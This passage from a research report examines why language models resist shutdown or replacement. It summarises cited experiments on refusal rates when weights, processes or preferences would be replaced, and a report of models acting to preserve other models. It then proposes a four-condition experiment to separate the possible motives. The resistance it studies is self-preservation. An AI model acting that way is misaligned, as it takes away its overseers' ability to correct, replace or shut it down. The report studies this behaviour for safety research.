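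Calling the replacement a fine-tuned version of the old system lowered the rate from 76.6% to 67.9% in one Qwen model, and from 33.2% to 16.7% in its reasoning version. The prompt's description of the replacement can therefore change the result even if the replacement's performance stays the same.

Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, tested several kinds of ending separately. They asked models to approve a change that would end one attribute of their deployment, and told them that both options met the team's requirements. They also trained versions of five models, each to identify with a single attribute, using statements such as "You ARE your weight file" that expressed no preferences or intentions. The table averages their results for the five models.

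| What would end | Untrained models that refuse | Range across untrained models | Refusals after training to identify with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parameters, replaced by a new set | 53% | 38–64% | 71% |
| The running process, replaced by one with the same parameters | 29% | 0–100% | 62% |
| The rest of the model series | 39% | 3–92% | 82% |
| The objective, replaced by another | 69% | 31–97% | 69% |
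| The preferences, replaced by others | 97% | 92–100% | 91% |

Untrained models objected much less to having their process ended than to having their preferences changed. A refusal isn't necessarily resistance, since nobody had ordered the change and a careful operator might also reject a change that had no benefit. One untrained model often declined to answer. Hao and Ho report in their summary that training increased refusals in all five cases, but their model-by-model results show a clear increase only in the first three.

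The models also had to decide whether to approve a shutdown that would end their process and delete their parameters while another system took over the work. Untrained models approved 47% of the time if the other system was identical to them and 58% if it was unrelated. Models trained to identify with their parameters approved 74% of the time for an identical system and 18% for an unrelated one, while those trained to identify with their running process approved 11% and 5% of the time. A successor therefore made shutdown more acceptable mainly when it preserved what the model had been trained to identify with. All of these choices were hypothetical, and the models had no tools.

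Models may also act against a shutdown that doesn't affect them. Fortune (2026) describes University of California research in which models acted to preserve other models. The researchers suggest that this behavior may come from patterns in human data or from a general aversion to harming other agents. A model's aversion to losing its own influence wouldn't explain it.

### A comparison that could separate the explanations

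In the maths and software experiments, stopping leaves the task unfinished and also ends the model's influence, so resistance could come from either. To separate them, researchers could interrupt the same task at the same point and vary only what happens next:

- Halted: the process ends and nobody finishes the task.
- Disconnected: the process keeps working on the task, but none of its output leaves the machine.
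- Successor: the process ends and another system finishes the task.
- Sealed: the process moves to a simulated environment, where it can act freely but can't continue the task or affect anything outside.

None of the experiments above includes all four. The table shows what we would expect from a model that cares about only one thing.

| What the model cares about | Halted | Disconnected | Successor | Sealed |
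|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone finishing the task | Resists | Resists | Accepts | Resists |
| Working on the task itself | Resists | Accepts | Resists | Resists |
| Keeping its process running | Resists | Accepts | Resists | Accepts |
| Influencing the outside world | Resists | Resists | Resists | Resists |
| Influencing some environment, real or simulated | Resists | Resists | Resists | Accepts |

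Halting the process gives the same result in every row, so halting alone can't distinguish these explanations. The storeroom robot fits the first row if its task is to keep the crates in arrangement 4. Its incentive to avoid shutdown is then 14 in the halted, disconnected and sealed conditions, and 0 if a successor keeps the crates in that arrangement.

Researchers could build this comparison on ShutdownMod by keeping the signed request and changing only the sentence about what will follow. They would also have to keep the shutdown equally permanent in all four conditions, because a chance of restarting reduces the loss.

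A model that treats every request as suspect would resist in all four conditions, and so would one that has the goal of influencing the outside world. The experiment therefore needs a control, such as a one-minute pause after which the model resumes its task. If the model resists the pause as often as it resists the other interruptions, its resistance isn't evidence that it has that goal.

Researchers also need many runs because the rates in current models are low. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 3.6% to 1.8% at the 5% significance level, they would need about 1,300 independent runs per condition. ShutdownMod runs 3,000 tests per model and collection but reuses the same 50 tasks, so the tests provide less information than 3,000 independent runs.
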